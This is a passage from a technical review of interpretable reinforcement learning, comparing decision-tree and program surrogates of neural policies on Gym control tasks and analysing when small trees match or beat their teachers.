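| MountainCar-v0 | DQN | −101.2 | −104.1 | oblique tree, depth 1 | Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) |
| MountainCar-v0 | DQN | −101 | −102 | axis-parallel tree, up to 340 leaves | Ringer and Tokic |
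| MountainCarContinuous-v0 | TD3 | 91.4 | 91.1 | axis-parallel tree, depth 3 | Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) |
| MountainCarContinuous-v0 | TD3 | 93.5 | 94.2 | oblique tree, depth 1 | Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) |
| MountainCarContinuous-v0 | SAC | 94 | 94 | axis-parallel tree, up to 1,024 leaves | Ringer and Tokic |
| Acrobot-v1 | DQN | ≥ −100 | ≥ −100 | oblique tree, depth 1 | Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) |
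| Acrobot-v1 | PPO | −84 | −86 | axis-parallel tree, up to 1,024 leaves | Ringer and Tokic |
| Pendulum-v0 | TD3 | −154.2 | −1,241.2 | axis-parallel tree, depth 3 | Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) |
| Pendulum-v1 | TD3 | ≥ −170 | ≥ −170 | oblique tree, depth 5 | Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) |
| Pendulum-v1 | PPO | −174 | −207 | axis-parallel tree, up to 1,024 leaves | Ringer and Tokic |
| LunarLander-v2 | PPO | ≥ 200 | ≥ 200 | oblique tree, depth 2 | Engelhardt and colleagues (2023) |
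| LunarLander-v2 | PPO | 149 | 233 | axis-parallel tree, up to 1,024 leaves | Ringer and Tokic |
| LunarLanderContinuous-v2 | SAC | 262 | 236 | axis-parallel tree, 1,024 leaves | Ringer and Tokic |

A ≥ marks returns that Engelhardt and colleagues plotted but did not report as numbers. For these, the table gives the solved threshold, which both policies reached.

Normalised against a random baseline of −200, the returns of the three MountainCar trees are between 0.96 and 0.99. The worst result is on Pendulum, where the depth-3 trees from 2022 failed completely. For comparison, a pendulum that hung straight down for all 200 steps would score about −1,974.

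Papers also set different thresholds for a successful Pendulum policy. Engelhardt and colleagues chose −170, Ringer and Tokic −200, and Kohler and colleagues −400. Ringer and Tokic's teacher scored −174, which meets the −200 and −400 thresholds, while their tree scored −207, which meets only the −400 threshold.

### Very small trees on CartPole

VIPER's CartPole tree has three nodes, one test and two leaves, and it earned the maximum reward of 200. Bastani and colleagues trained the teacher to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, which the standard task does not require. Their tree for the version without this requirement also earned 200, but they do not give its size.

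A single axis-parallel test seems to be enough only for short episodes. On CartPole-v0, which lasts 200 steps, the depth-1 tree that Engelhardt and colleagues cloned in 2022 used only the sign of the pole's angular velocity. It did fairly well, but their axis-parallel trees needed depth 3 for a perfect score. On CartPole-v1, which lasts 500 steps, axis-parallel trees needed depth 3 to reach a score of 475, even with ITER.

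The depth-3 tree from 2022 was simple enough for the researchers to improve by hand. They noticed that its seven leaves nearly amount to two rules:

- If the pole's angular velocity is below 0.08 in either direction, push the cart towards the side the pole leans to.
- Otherwise, push it in the direction the pole is moving.

This policy earned 200 on CartPole-v0 and 499 on CartPole-v1. The rule they wrote before seeing the tree earned only 488 on v1, even though it also used the previous action. On MountainCar, they simplified the tree by replacing its one "coast" leaf with "accelerate left", and its return stayed at about −105.

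### Oblique and axis-parallel trees

In 2023, Engelhardt and colleagues recorded the smallest depth at which each kind of tree solved a task. They tested depths up to 10, so "over 10" means no tree succeeded. The first two columns of results are for ITER and the last two are for behaviour cloning.

| Task | Oblique, ITER | Axis-parallel, ITER | Oblique, cloning | Axis-parallel, cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
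| Acrobot-v1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole-v1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| CartPole-SwingUp-v1 | 7 | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 |
| LunarLander-v2 | 2 | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 |
| MountainCar-v0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MountainCarContinuous-v0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum-v1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | over 10 |

On Acrobot and MountainCarContinuous, one test of one variable is enough. The 2022 tree of depth 1 for MountainCarContinuous pushed the car in the direction it was already moving. On the other five tasks, the results from very shallow trees depend on oblique splits. LunarLander is the clearest example, since an oblique tree solved it with three tests and no axis-parallel tree solved it with up to 1,023.

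Oblique splits alone do not help much. If "over 10" counts as 10, the depths with cloning add up to 37 for oblique trees and 38 for axis-parallel trees. With ITER, they add up to 18 and 35. Shallow trees therefore needed both oblique splits and states from outside the teacher's usual path. The comparison favours oblique trees somewhat, because Engelhardt and colleagues grew ten of them each time and kept the best, but they did this with cloning too, where it made little difference.

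Depth is also a coarse measure. Engelhardt and colleagues warn that a tree may miss the threshold by a tiny margin and so appear to need another level.

Axis-parallel trees can solve LunarLander, despite the earlier result. Ringer and Tokic's tree averaged a reward of 233 with at most 1,024 leaves, the same number as a full tree of depth 10. They limited the number of leaves instead of the depth, so the tree could grow deeper where it needed more splits. They also used a different teacher and training data, so the depth limit may not be the only reason for the difference.

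Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) similarly found, in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, that oblique trees matched neural networks on tasks with discrete actions and clearly outperformed axis-parallel trees from VIPER. But they trained the oblique trees directly on reward, so the splits explain at most part of the advantage over VIPER.

### Reward-guided pruning

Ringer and Tokic's pruning method tests the tree again after removing each batch of rarely used nodes. It accepts a cut if the new return is at least

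min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

R_prev is the return of the previous tree, and the other three terms depend on the return of the original tree:

- Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, a fixed share of the original return.
- Φ is a floor below which the return may never fall.
- Γ is a ceiling on the requirement, equal to the original return minus Δ.

Suppose the original tree earns 236, each step may lose 10% of that, and the floor is half of it. Then Δ is about 24, the floor Φ is 118, and the ceiling Γ is about 212. If the previous tree earned 220, the next one needs at least 196. If the previous tree earned 250 through luck, the next one needs about 212, but without the ceiling it would need 226, and a good cut might fail. Small losses can add up because each step compares the tree with its predecessor, but the floor limits the total.

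The pseudocode in the appendix instead takes the lower of R_prev − Δ and Φ, which would let the return keep falling below the floor. Ringer and Tokic do not say which version produced their results.

On most tasks, pruning the tree lowered the return slowly at first, then sharply once the tree became too small. CartPole needed very few leaves, and one of the last pruning steps reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the return. On Acrobot, some pruned trees did better than the original.

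LunarLanderContinuous had a much less regular trace. (Ringer and Tokic label this task v2 when they compare the tree with its teacher and v3 here.) These are some of the steps:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 | 52.4% |
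| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves passed the threshold of 200, while trees with four times as many leaves failed. This is probably because removing a node can remove a harmful decision, so further pruning may recover reward that an earlier cut lost.

Some of the variation is noise. If each average covers 100 episodes, its standard error is between 9 and 16 points. The 38-point drop from 32 to 31 leaves is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it could be partly due to chance. The trees with 29 to 33 leaves averaged 187, which suggests 206 overstates how well a tree of this size performs.

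The large standard deviations probably come from crashes. A tree that earned 260 in two thirds of its episodes and −100 in the rest would average 140 with a standard deviation of 170, close to the result for the tree with 116 leaves. A user would care more about the crashes than about the average reward, which looks like a moderate loss.

### Trade-off curves for different kinds of policy

For each task, Kohler and colleagues kept the DAgger surrogate with the highest return in each class of linear policy, tree or small neural network. They then ran the chosen policies for 100 new episodes and plotted return against two measures of simplicity, inference time and program size.

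Across the classic control tasks, surrogates almost always matched their teachers, and small networks tended to do better than the other families. On LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing return, but simplifying them further reduced it. A small network gave the best balance of return and simplicity on this task under both measures of simplicity.

These networks were very small for deep reinforcement learning. On LunarLander, the four sizes had between 36 and 484 weights and biases. The smallest was close in size to the depth-2 oblique tree of Engelhardt and colleagues, which has 31 parameters.

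The two studies may disagree about oblique trees because they grew the trees differently. Engelhardt and colleagues used an algorithm designed for oblique splits. Kohler and colleagues list CART, which can make an oblique split only if it receives a weighted sum as an input. They do not say which sums they supplied. A poor choice of sums would put oblique trees at a disadvantage, so their result does not show that a network is better than the best oblique tree.

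The networks may also have had an advantage because their teachers were networks too. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unimportant because they aimed to compare finished policies, not imitation methods.

### Surrogates that beat their teachers

Engelhardt and colleagues reported in 2023 that oblique trees trained with ITER surpassed their teachers on six of seven tasks, though on one of the six, CartPole-v1, the tree only equalled the teacher's score of 500, which is the maximum. The other five are Acrobot and MountainCarContinuous at depth 1, LunarLander at depth 3, MountainCar at depth 4 and Pendulum at depth 6. Ringer and Tokic found a much larger gain on LunarLander, where the tree averaged 233 and the teacher 149.

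#### Do simpler policies generalise better?

Engelhardt and colleagues think the teachers' policies are needlessly complicated and that small trees leave out the teachers' mistakes. The MountainCarContinuous results fit this explanation well. The tree earned its highest return at depth 1, and its return fell towards the teacher's as it grew deeper and copied the teacher more closely.

Simplicity explains the results on the other tasks less well. On LunarLander, MountainCar and Pendulum, trees beat the teacher only when they were deeper than needed to solve the task, whereas the smallest successful trees should have the largest lead if simplicity were the main cause. On MountainCar, the trees of depth 1 and 2 that Engelhardt and colleagues plot earned −104.1 and −106.9, both worse than the teacher's −101.2. They describe these small trees as slightly better than the teacher, but that is true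 only on the continuous version of the task.

They also point to states where the MountainCar teacher chooses strange actions, including some where the car is moving rapidly to the left or right. But the teacher never visits some of these states, so its mistakes there can't lower its return or explain why a tree beats it.

Ringer and Tokic suggest that their LunarLander teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. This is doubtful because the tree was not much simpler. With 1,024 leaves, it would hold 3,070 numbers, compared with 4,996 in a PPO network of the default size. Overfitting also usually means doing well on training data and badly on new data, but the teacher was trained and tested on the same task with random starting states.

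#### Was the teacher weak?

The teacher's return of 149 is well below the LunarLander threshold of 200, which leaves a surrogate plenty of room to improve. Ringer and Tokic's results on the six other tasks in the table support this explanation, since every teacher passed the threshold and no tree beat its teacher by even one point. In the ReShap experiments, a LunarLander surrogate similarly earned nearly twice as much as its teacher, which was probably weak.

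A weak teacher leaves room for a surrogate to do better, but doesn't explain why this one did, since a perfect copy would be just as weak. The teacher's standard deviation was only 34 points, which suggests that the teacher rarely crashed. Perhaps it often hovered until time ran out and missed the 100 points for coming to rest. A tree with coarser control might end up on the ground more often. Ringer and Tokic did not report how the episodes ended, so this is a guess.

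#### Did the researchers pick a lucky tree?

ITER grows 110 oblique trees over its initial fit and ten further rounds, then returns the best one. Picking the best can find a tree that really is better than the others, but it also favours trees that were lucky in the test episodes.

The second effect would make the best of ten equally good trees appear about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, and the best of 110 about 2.5. With 100 episodes per tree and the standard deviations that Ringer and Tokic report, the overestimate for 110 trees would be about 2.5 points on MountainCar, 0.5 on MountainCarContinuous and 15 on LunarLander. Engelhardt and colleagues averaged over ten repetitions, but this does not remove the overestimate, because each repetition includes the same kind of selection.

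Testing the chosen tree on new episodes would remove it, but not every study did so:

- Kohler and colleagues ran their chosen policies for 100 new episodes.
- Engelhardt and colleagues describe no separate test in 2023. They did compare some MountainCar policies from the same starting states, but do not say whether these states were new.
- Ringer and Tokic describe no separate test of their pruned trees. However, they did not choose the unpruned LunarLander tree by its return, so selection can't explain its lead of 84 points.
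- Bastani and colleagues chose VIPER's tree by cross-validation and mention no further test. This matters little on CartPole, where the tree earned the maximum.

The 2022 paper by Engelhardt and colleagues provides another check because its results are averages over five runs, without picking the best tree. None of its depth-3 trees beat a neural teacher. In 2023, axis-parallel trees trained by cloning beat the MountainCar teacher at depth 3, again without picking the best of ten. The same kind of tree lost to its teacher by four points on that task in 2022, so small leads like these may depend on the teacher and the run.

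The weak teacher best explains the one large gain. The smaller gains could come from selection, simplicity or both. Kohler and colleagues found that simpler policies sometimes earn more even on new episodes, but their clearest example is the Atari game Pong, not a classic control task.

### The PIRL results that did not reproduce

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) published one of the earliest sets of results for these tasks in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PIRL, searches for a short program that imitates a neural teacher. They set the numbers in each program in two ways, once with a logic solver and once with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results from earlier values to choose the next ones to try. Engelhardt and colleagues then wrote their own code for the published policies and ran each policy for 100 episodes.

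| Task | Teacher | Program, logic solver | Program, Bayesian optimisation | Re-run in 2022 | Re-run in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot-v1 | −63.2 | −84.2 | −127.2 | not tested | −93.3 |
| CartPole-v0 | 197.5 | 183.2 | 143.2 | 106.0 | 46.7 |
| MountainCar-v0 | −84.7 | −108.1 | −143.9 | −162.6 | −163.0 |

Only the Acrobot result held up. The Acrobot program is a single axis-parallel test that applies torque in one direction if the first joint's angular velocity is below −0.1357 and in the other direction otherwise. It passed the threshold of −100, which agrees with the finding that one test is enough for this task.

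The MountainCar program, as printed, accelerates left when the car is moving right, so the car never builds up momentum. It scored −200 in every episode. Engelhardt and colleagues assumed a misprint and swapped the two actions, which raised the score to −163.0. But the swapped program accelerates left whenever the car is beyond position 0.25, which slows it as it approaches the flag at 0.5. It seems more likely that the misprint is a wrong inequality sign in the program's velocity test. With that sign corrected, the program pushes the car in the direction it is moving and always accelerates to the right near the flag. Engelhardt and colleagues do not report trying this version.

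The CartPole program adds up recent cart positions, subtracts the pole's angular velocity, and pushes left if the result is positive. Verma and colleagues limited such sums to the last five observations in their driving experiments, but they do not say how many they used on CartPole. This missing detail may be why the two re-runs gave such different returns. When the cart is right of centre, the position term favours a push to the left, the opposite of the successful oblique rule from 2023. A longer sum would give this term more weight and probably make the pole fall sooner.

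When re-run, the printed programs for CartPole and MountainCar do not earn the published returns. This does not mean the method failed, because Verma and colleagues printed one program per task and did not state which search produced it. Even the published returns include a clear loss on CartPole, where the teacher reached the threshold of 195 but neither program did.

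## Does the trade-off come from the task or from the training method?

On Pendulum, depth-3 trees trained by behaviour cloning failed completely, but a depth-5 oblique tree trained on better states solved the task. So a low return from one small tree doesn't show that no small tree can do the task, because the training method may have failed to find one that can. Researchers disagree about how often simple models have to perform worse, in control and in machine learning generally.

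### The dispute over the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data consist of meaningful variables, logistic regression and short lists of rules often predict about as well as deep networks. Simpler models are commonly assumed to be less accurate, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated this assumption with a chart in the funding announcement for its Explainable AI programme. Rudin objects that the chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

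One of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences, predicts re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the researchers could read the models, they found errors in the data more easily, and correcting these errors improved the predictions significantly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, concludes that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff".

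Most of the Gym control tasks meet Rudin's condition, since their variables are positions, angles and velocities. But Rudin's examples are predictions, where one wrong answer does not affect the next case. In control, errors can compound, so a simplification that reduces a classifier's accuracy by only 1% could eliminate most of a policy's reward.

A trade-off always exists in the sense that the best small tree can never beat the best large tree, because any small tree can be rewritten as a larger one by adding redundant tests. Rudin claims that the difference is often negligible. Rudin also notes that when CART or a similar algorithm gives poor results, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm failed or the size limit was too strict.

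### Three sources of lost reward

A simple calculation separates these causes. Let J be the expected return and consider four policies:

- π* is the best policy of any kind.
- π_C is the best policy in the simple class, for example among trees of depth 3.
- π_I is the policy in that class that best imitates the teacher.
- π̂ is the surrogate that the algorithm actually finds.

The total loss is then

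J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_C)] + [J(π_C) − J(π_I)] + [J(π_I) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the performance lost by restricting the policy class, which no training method can recover. The second is the loss from imitating an unsuitable teacher, meaning one whose closest simple copy is not the best simple policy. The third is the loss from imperfect search, which can be negative if the algorithm happens to find a better policy than the closest copy. Direct optimisation, which trains the simple policy on reward, removes the second bracket but usually makes the search harder.

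Most papers report only the return of π̂, which is not enough to separate the three. Measuring the limit of the class requires knowing how well the best simple policy performs. Researchers have worked this out for certain mazes and some small decision problems.

### The maze theorem

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that a shallow tree can be an optimal policy for any maze that meets these conditions:

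- The agent stands on a grid in d dimensions, and each action moves it one step along one axis.
- The only obstacles are k boxes aligned with the axes, in known positions.
- Each step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal.
- Moves are deterministic, or every move fails with the same probability and leaves the agent where it was.

For every such maze, there is an oblique tree of depth O(log k + 2^d) that follows a shortest path from every state. In two dimensions, the proof works as follows:

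1. Draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal and along every edge of every obstacle. The lines divide the plane into rectangles, each either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Call the points where the lines cross "corners". Any shortest path can be rearranged, without making it longer, so that it leaves each rectangle at a corner.
3. Use a standard shortest-path algorithm to compute the distance V(c) from each corner c to the goal.
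4. From a state s, go to the corner of the current rectangle with the smallest d(s, c) + V(c), where d counts the steps to the corner.

The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, which takes about log k tests per dimension. It then compares the rectangle's corners, at most 2^d of them. Doubling the number of obstacles therefore adds about one test per dimension.

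Kohler and colleagues ask how Mansour and colleagues can know that people would understand these oblique trees. The tests are easier to explain than the CartPole rule, because each one compares the lengths of two routes. The size of the whole tree is a bigger problem, since the theorem limits only its depth. With 10 obstacles in two dimensions, there can be 21 lines in each direction, which form 22 × 22 = 484 rectangles. A reader could work out one action with about 13 tests, but might have to read hundreds of leaves to understand the whole policy.

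The theorem also doesn't apply to the Gym control tasks. Its proof requires an agent that can cross any free rectangle directly, one coordinate at a time. In MountainCar, an action changes the velocity, which then changes the position, so the car can't move freely between neighbouring states. The number of dimensions would be another problem, since comparing the corners alone could take 2⁸ − 1 = 255 tests with LunarLander's eight variables. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether the result extends beyond mazes.

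### OMDT: optimal trees for small problems

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compute the best small tree instead of proving that one exists. Their method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), needs a finite list of states and the exact probability of every transition. It uses no teacher, and turns the whole problem into one optimisation program:

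1. Define a frequency x(s, a) for every state and action. This is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The return is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a), where r is the expected reward.
2. Require the frequencies to be consistent. The visits to each state must equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from other states:
   Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)
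   Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′.
3. Describe the tree with variables that can only be 0 or 1. They select one variable and threshold for each node and one action for each leaf, and they trace the path of every state through the tree.
4. Connect the two parts with x(s, a) ≤ M × π(s, a), where π(s, a) is 1 if the tree takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. This forces the frequency of every other action to zero.
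5. Use a solver to find the values that maximise the return.

M has to be at least as large as any possible frequency. With γ = 0.99, a state that the agent never leaves has a frequency of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so M is 100. Without the tree constraints in steps 3 and 4, the program would find the best policy of any kind.

The solver keeps track of the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. When the best tree's return equals the bound, the tree is provably optimal.

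#### The comparison with VIPER

Vos and Verwer tested OMDT and VIPER on 13 small problems, using trees of depth 3 and giving OMDT two hours for each problem. VIPER imitated an optimal teacher, so a weak teacher can't explain its losses. The table shows some of the normalised returns, with an optimal policy scoring 1.

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT | OMDT's tree proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
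| FrozenLake 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| FrozenLake 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| FrozenLake 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Traffic intersection | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

Vos and Verwer count 11 wins for OMDT on 13 problems, but three of these are ties, so OMDT did better on eight and worse on two. On eight of the 13, its trees came close to the unrestricted optimum, so limiting the policy to seven tests reduced reward only slightly there. Direct optimisation can also lose reward through imperfect search. On tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, the solver ran out of time before it found a tree as good as VIPER's.

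Where the solver proved its tree optimal, we can separate the loss caused by the size limit from other losses. On the 4 × 4 FrozenLake, the best depth-3 tree scores 0.96, so the size limit lowers the score by 0.04. VIPER's tree scores a further 0.29 lower because of its teacher, its search or both.

On the XOR task, VIPER's loss of 0.66 comes entirely from imperfect search. The agent has to choose between two actions based on two coordinates, and the right action depends on whether exactly one of them is above a threshold. Three tests are enough to represent the optimal policy perfectly, so neither the policy class nor the teacher accounts for the loss. CART, the learner inside VIPER, picks one split at a time, and the first split brings no visible improvement because both sides still contain an even mix of actions.

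#### Nodes spent on states the surrogate never reaches

FrozenLake shows the effect of an unsuitable teacher. The agent crosses a frozen grid from one corner to a goal while avoiding holes. The ice is slippery, so if the agent tries to go up, it goes left, up or right with equal probability. On the 12 × 12 grid, Vos and Verwer plotted 10,000 runs of each tree. The optimal teacher often passed through the right-hand side of the grid, and VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy the teacher there. But VIPER's tree rarely got that far, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT used its leaves on the states that its own tree reached.

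VIPER collects states that its trees visit, which should reduce this problem, but it also keeps the states from the teacher's first episodes and from all earlier trees. Even in the states the tree visits, the labels are the teacher's actions, which may only be useful as part of a sequence of actions that the tree is too small to reproduce.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani et al., 2021) introduces a task called PotholeWorld that makes the problem easier to see. The agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road and earns a point per unit. Lane 1 gives 10% less reward but has no potholes, while the agent loses 5 points for each pothole it hits in the other two lanes. A perfect driver switches between lanes 2 and 3 and earns about 50 points. A tree needs many tests to copy every switch, and if it copies only some, it hits potholes. It could instead stay in lane 1 and earn about 45 points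 without any tests. VIPER's shallow trees copied the perfect driver badly, while those trained directly on reward used lane 1.

The best teacher for a small tree may therefore be a policy that performs worse than the optimal one but that a small tree can copy. On PotholeWorld, a teacher that always drove in lane 1 would get less reward than the perfect driver but produce a better shallow tree.

#### Larger finite problems

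*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make this kind of optimisation faster. It alternates between computing the value of every state under the current tree and searching for the tree that improves most on these values. This separates the states from one another, so several processors can work on them in parallel.

Xiong and colleagues tested SPOT on nine finite problems with 256 to 7,958 states and compared it with OMDT, but not with distilled trees. When each method ran for an hour, SPOT did better on five problems and worse on four. Some results improved greatly when SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. On the firewire problem, SPOT then reached a normalised return of 0.64, compared with 0.05 for OMDT after a full hour. They report this as a gain of 1,202%, which is large mainly because the baseline is close to zero. On another problem,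 a gain of 506% is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, which makes no practical difference.

SPOT provably converges to the optimum if some tree in the class represents an optimal policy. This guarantee does not cover problems where the trees are too small to represent an optimal policy, which are the ones where simplicity lowers performance.

### Direct optimisation on continuous tasks

OMDT and SPOT solve problems with finitely many states. Some Gym tasks, such as FrozenLake and blackjack, are like this, but CartPole and the other control tasks have continuous states. Even in CartPole, dividing each of the four variables into 10 intervals would give 10,000 states, about four times as many as in the tic-tac-toe problem. Researchers therefore optimise trees for these tasks approximately, using simulated episodes, and cannot prove that no better tree exists.

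#### Soft trees

In 2020, Silva and colleagues trained soft trees with PPO and then converted them into ordinary axis-parallel trees. The conversion lowered the average score by less than one point on CartPole, but on LunarLander the average fell from 97.9 to −88. A soft tree's score therefore does not reliably predict the score of the readable tree made from it.

Training a soft tree can also get stuck. Silva and colleagues analysed a problem with four states in a row, in which the tree has one split and the best threshold is 2.5. With Q-learning, the updates fall to zero at five different thresholds, so training may stop at the wrong one. With a policy gradient, the approach PPO uses, they fall to zero only at about 2.465. Even so, Vos and Verwer found that these trees did no better than random policies on their 13 problems and left them out of the comparison.

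#### Iterative bounding MDPs

Topin and colleagues make building the tree part of the task. The agent sees only a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. Before it acts, it can test a variable against a threshold, which narrows the bounds but incurs a small penalty. On CartPole, it might test whether the pole's angle is above zero, then whether the angular velocity is, and then push right. After the push, the bounds return to their widest values.

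Because the agent's choices depend only on the bounds, its policy is equivalent to a decision tree. A neural network can learn the policy with a slightly modified version of a standard algorithm such as DQN or PPO, and the researchers can then write it out as a tree without loss. But the agent has to learn which tests to make as well as how to act. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that this limits the method to very simple tasks.

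Topin and colleagues tested only one Gym task, CartPole. With depth-2 trees and 200 steps per episode, three versions of their method earned average rewards between 198.7 and 200, and VIPER averaged 200. The clearest gains came on tasks they designed themselves. On one of these, in which the agent has to make items in the right order, their trees averaged a depth of about 4 and VIPER's about 6, with nearly the same reward.

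#### SYMPOL

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains an ordinary axis-parallel tree with PPO. Each split in the tree is a yes-or-no test, which has no useful gradient because a small change in its threshold usually doesn't change the result. SYMPOL therefore uses the yes-or-no tests when the tree chooses actions, but calculates the updates as if the tests were smooth. A neural network estimates the value function during training, and only the tree is needed afterwards.

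The table compares directly optimised trees with distilled ones. For distillation, Silva and colleagues used behaviour cloning, Topin and colleagues used VIPER, and Marton and colleagues used a simplified version of VIPER. The distilled trees shown for Marton and colleagues have a depth of 8.

| Study | Task | Directly optimised tree | Distilled tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | CartPole, 500 steps | 499.5 | 66.3 | 500 |
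| Silva and colleagues | LunarLander | −88 | −280.9 | 87.7 |
| Topin and colleagues | CartPole, 200 steps | 198.7 to 200 | 200 | not reported |
| Marton and colleagues | CartPole, 500 steps | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Marton and colleagues | Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Marton and colleagues | LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Marton and colleagues | MountainCarContinuous | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Marton and colleagues | Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |

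SYMPOL did much better than the distilled trees on Pendulum and LunarLander, and about as well on Acrobot and MountainCarContinuous. Its trees were also smaller, averaging 50.5 nodes (including leaves) after pruning, compared with 291.6 for the distilled trees of depth 8. Each return is an average over only 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs.

Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL has no "information loss", because people read the same tree that earns the reward in training. That tree can still earn less reward than a network, and on LunarLander it earned almost 300 points less. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may not be ideal for tasks based on physical relationships. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which presents the same results, also describes trees as best suited to categorical environments.

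#### How strong were the distilled trees?

Distillation can perform better than these comparisons suggest. Silva and colleagues' cloned tree averaged only 66.3 on CartPole, but Engelhardt and colleagues reached 475 in 2023 by cloning axis-parallel trees of depth 3. On Pendulum, their axis-parallel trees of depth 7 reached −170 with ITER, compared with −323 for SYMPOL with the same depth limit. Pruning made SYMPOL's trees smaller than full depth-7 trees, so the two may differ in size. Still, imitation alone can't explain the large gap between SYMPOL and the distilled trees on Pendulum.

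Axis-parallel trees can also score higher on LunarLander than SYMPOL's did. Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees averaged 233 with up to 1,024 leaves, and about 187 with 29 to 33 leaves on the continuous version of the task. SYMPOL's trees could have up to 128 leaves, although their depth limit rules out some shapes available to Ringer and Tokic's. Imperfect search therefore probably explains much of SYMPOL's performance loss on LunarLander.

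Restricting the policy to an oblique tree may limit performance even less, since the oblique trees of Panda and colleagues matched neural networks on tasks with discrete actions. Neither result establishes the highest return a small tree can achieve on LunarLander, because nobody has computed an upper bound like OMDT's for that task.

### Control programs written by language models

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write control programs. The model receives a description of the task and proposes a program, which a simulator tests. The method needs no teacher, so it avoids the performance lost through imitation. A general programming language can also express almost any policy, so the policy class limits performance less than it does with small trees. Most of the difficulty is in finding a good program, and a long program may be no easier to read than a large tree.

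*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) uses a language model in an evolutionary search, where it writes new programs based on earlier ones. Visual feedback on each program's behaviour helps the model find and correct errors. On two standard control tasks, the resulting programs performed about as well as PPO. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) also uses a language model in an evolutionary search for policies.

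Language models are less suited to choosing the numbers in a program. According to *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), earlier methods relied on the model to guess these values, which often led to poor performance. A controller might correctly push the cart in the direction the pole leans but fail because one coefficient is too small. The paper's method therefore adds a numerical search that adjusts each program's parameters. Without this search, a researcher might blame the program's structure for a drop in performance caused by badly chosen numbers.

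The reward can also mislead the search. *CAMEL* (2025) used a language model to write Python policies for simulated robots in Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks. In Hopper-v4, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but a program that only keeps it standing earns 1,000 points. A program that moves forward unsteadily may earn less, even though it is closer to a good solution. *CAMEL* therefore had experts watch videos of the candidate programs instead of selecting programs by return alone.

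In September 2026, *Code to Control* reported programs that beat PPO on the Atari games Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The programs stayed ahead even when PPO trained for 20 million steps. They also ran faster, taking 11.4 microseconds to choose an action compared with 76.5 for PPO.

Textbooks and public code contain many working controllers for CartPole and similar Gym tasks, so a language model that writes a good program for these tasks may have seen a solution in its training data. The program is just as useful, and it still shows that a good readable program exists for the task, but it is weak evidence of how well the search method would work on an unfamiliar task. Researchers could test this by changing the physics enough that the published controllers fail.

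## What can a surrogate establish about the agent it imitates?

A readable surrogate can suggest how its teacher makes decisions, but only tests on the teacher can confirm this. A proof about the surrogate applies to the teacher only if both choose the same action in every state the proof relies on. Few simple surrogates match their teachers that closely.

### When a proof carries over to the teacher

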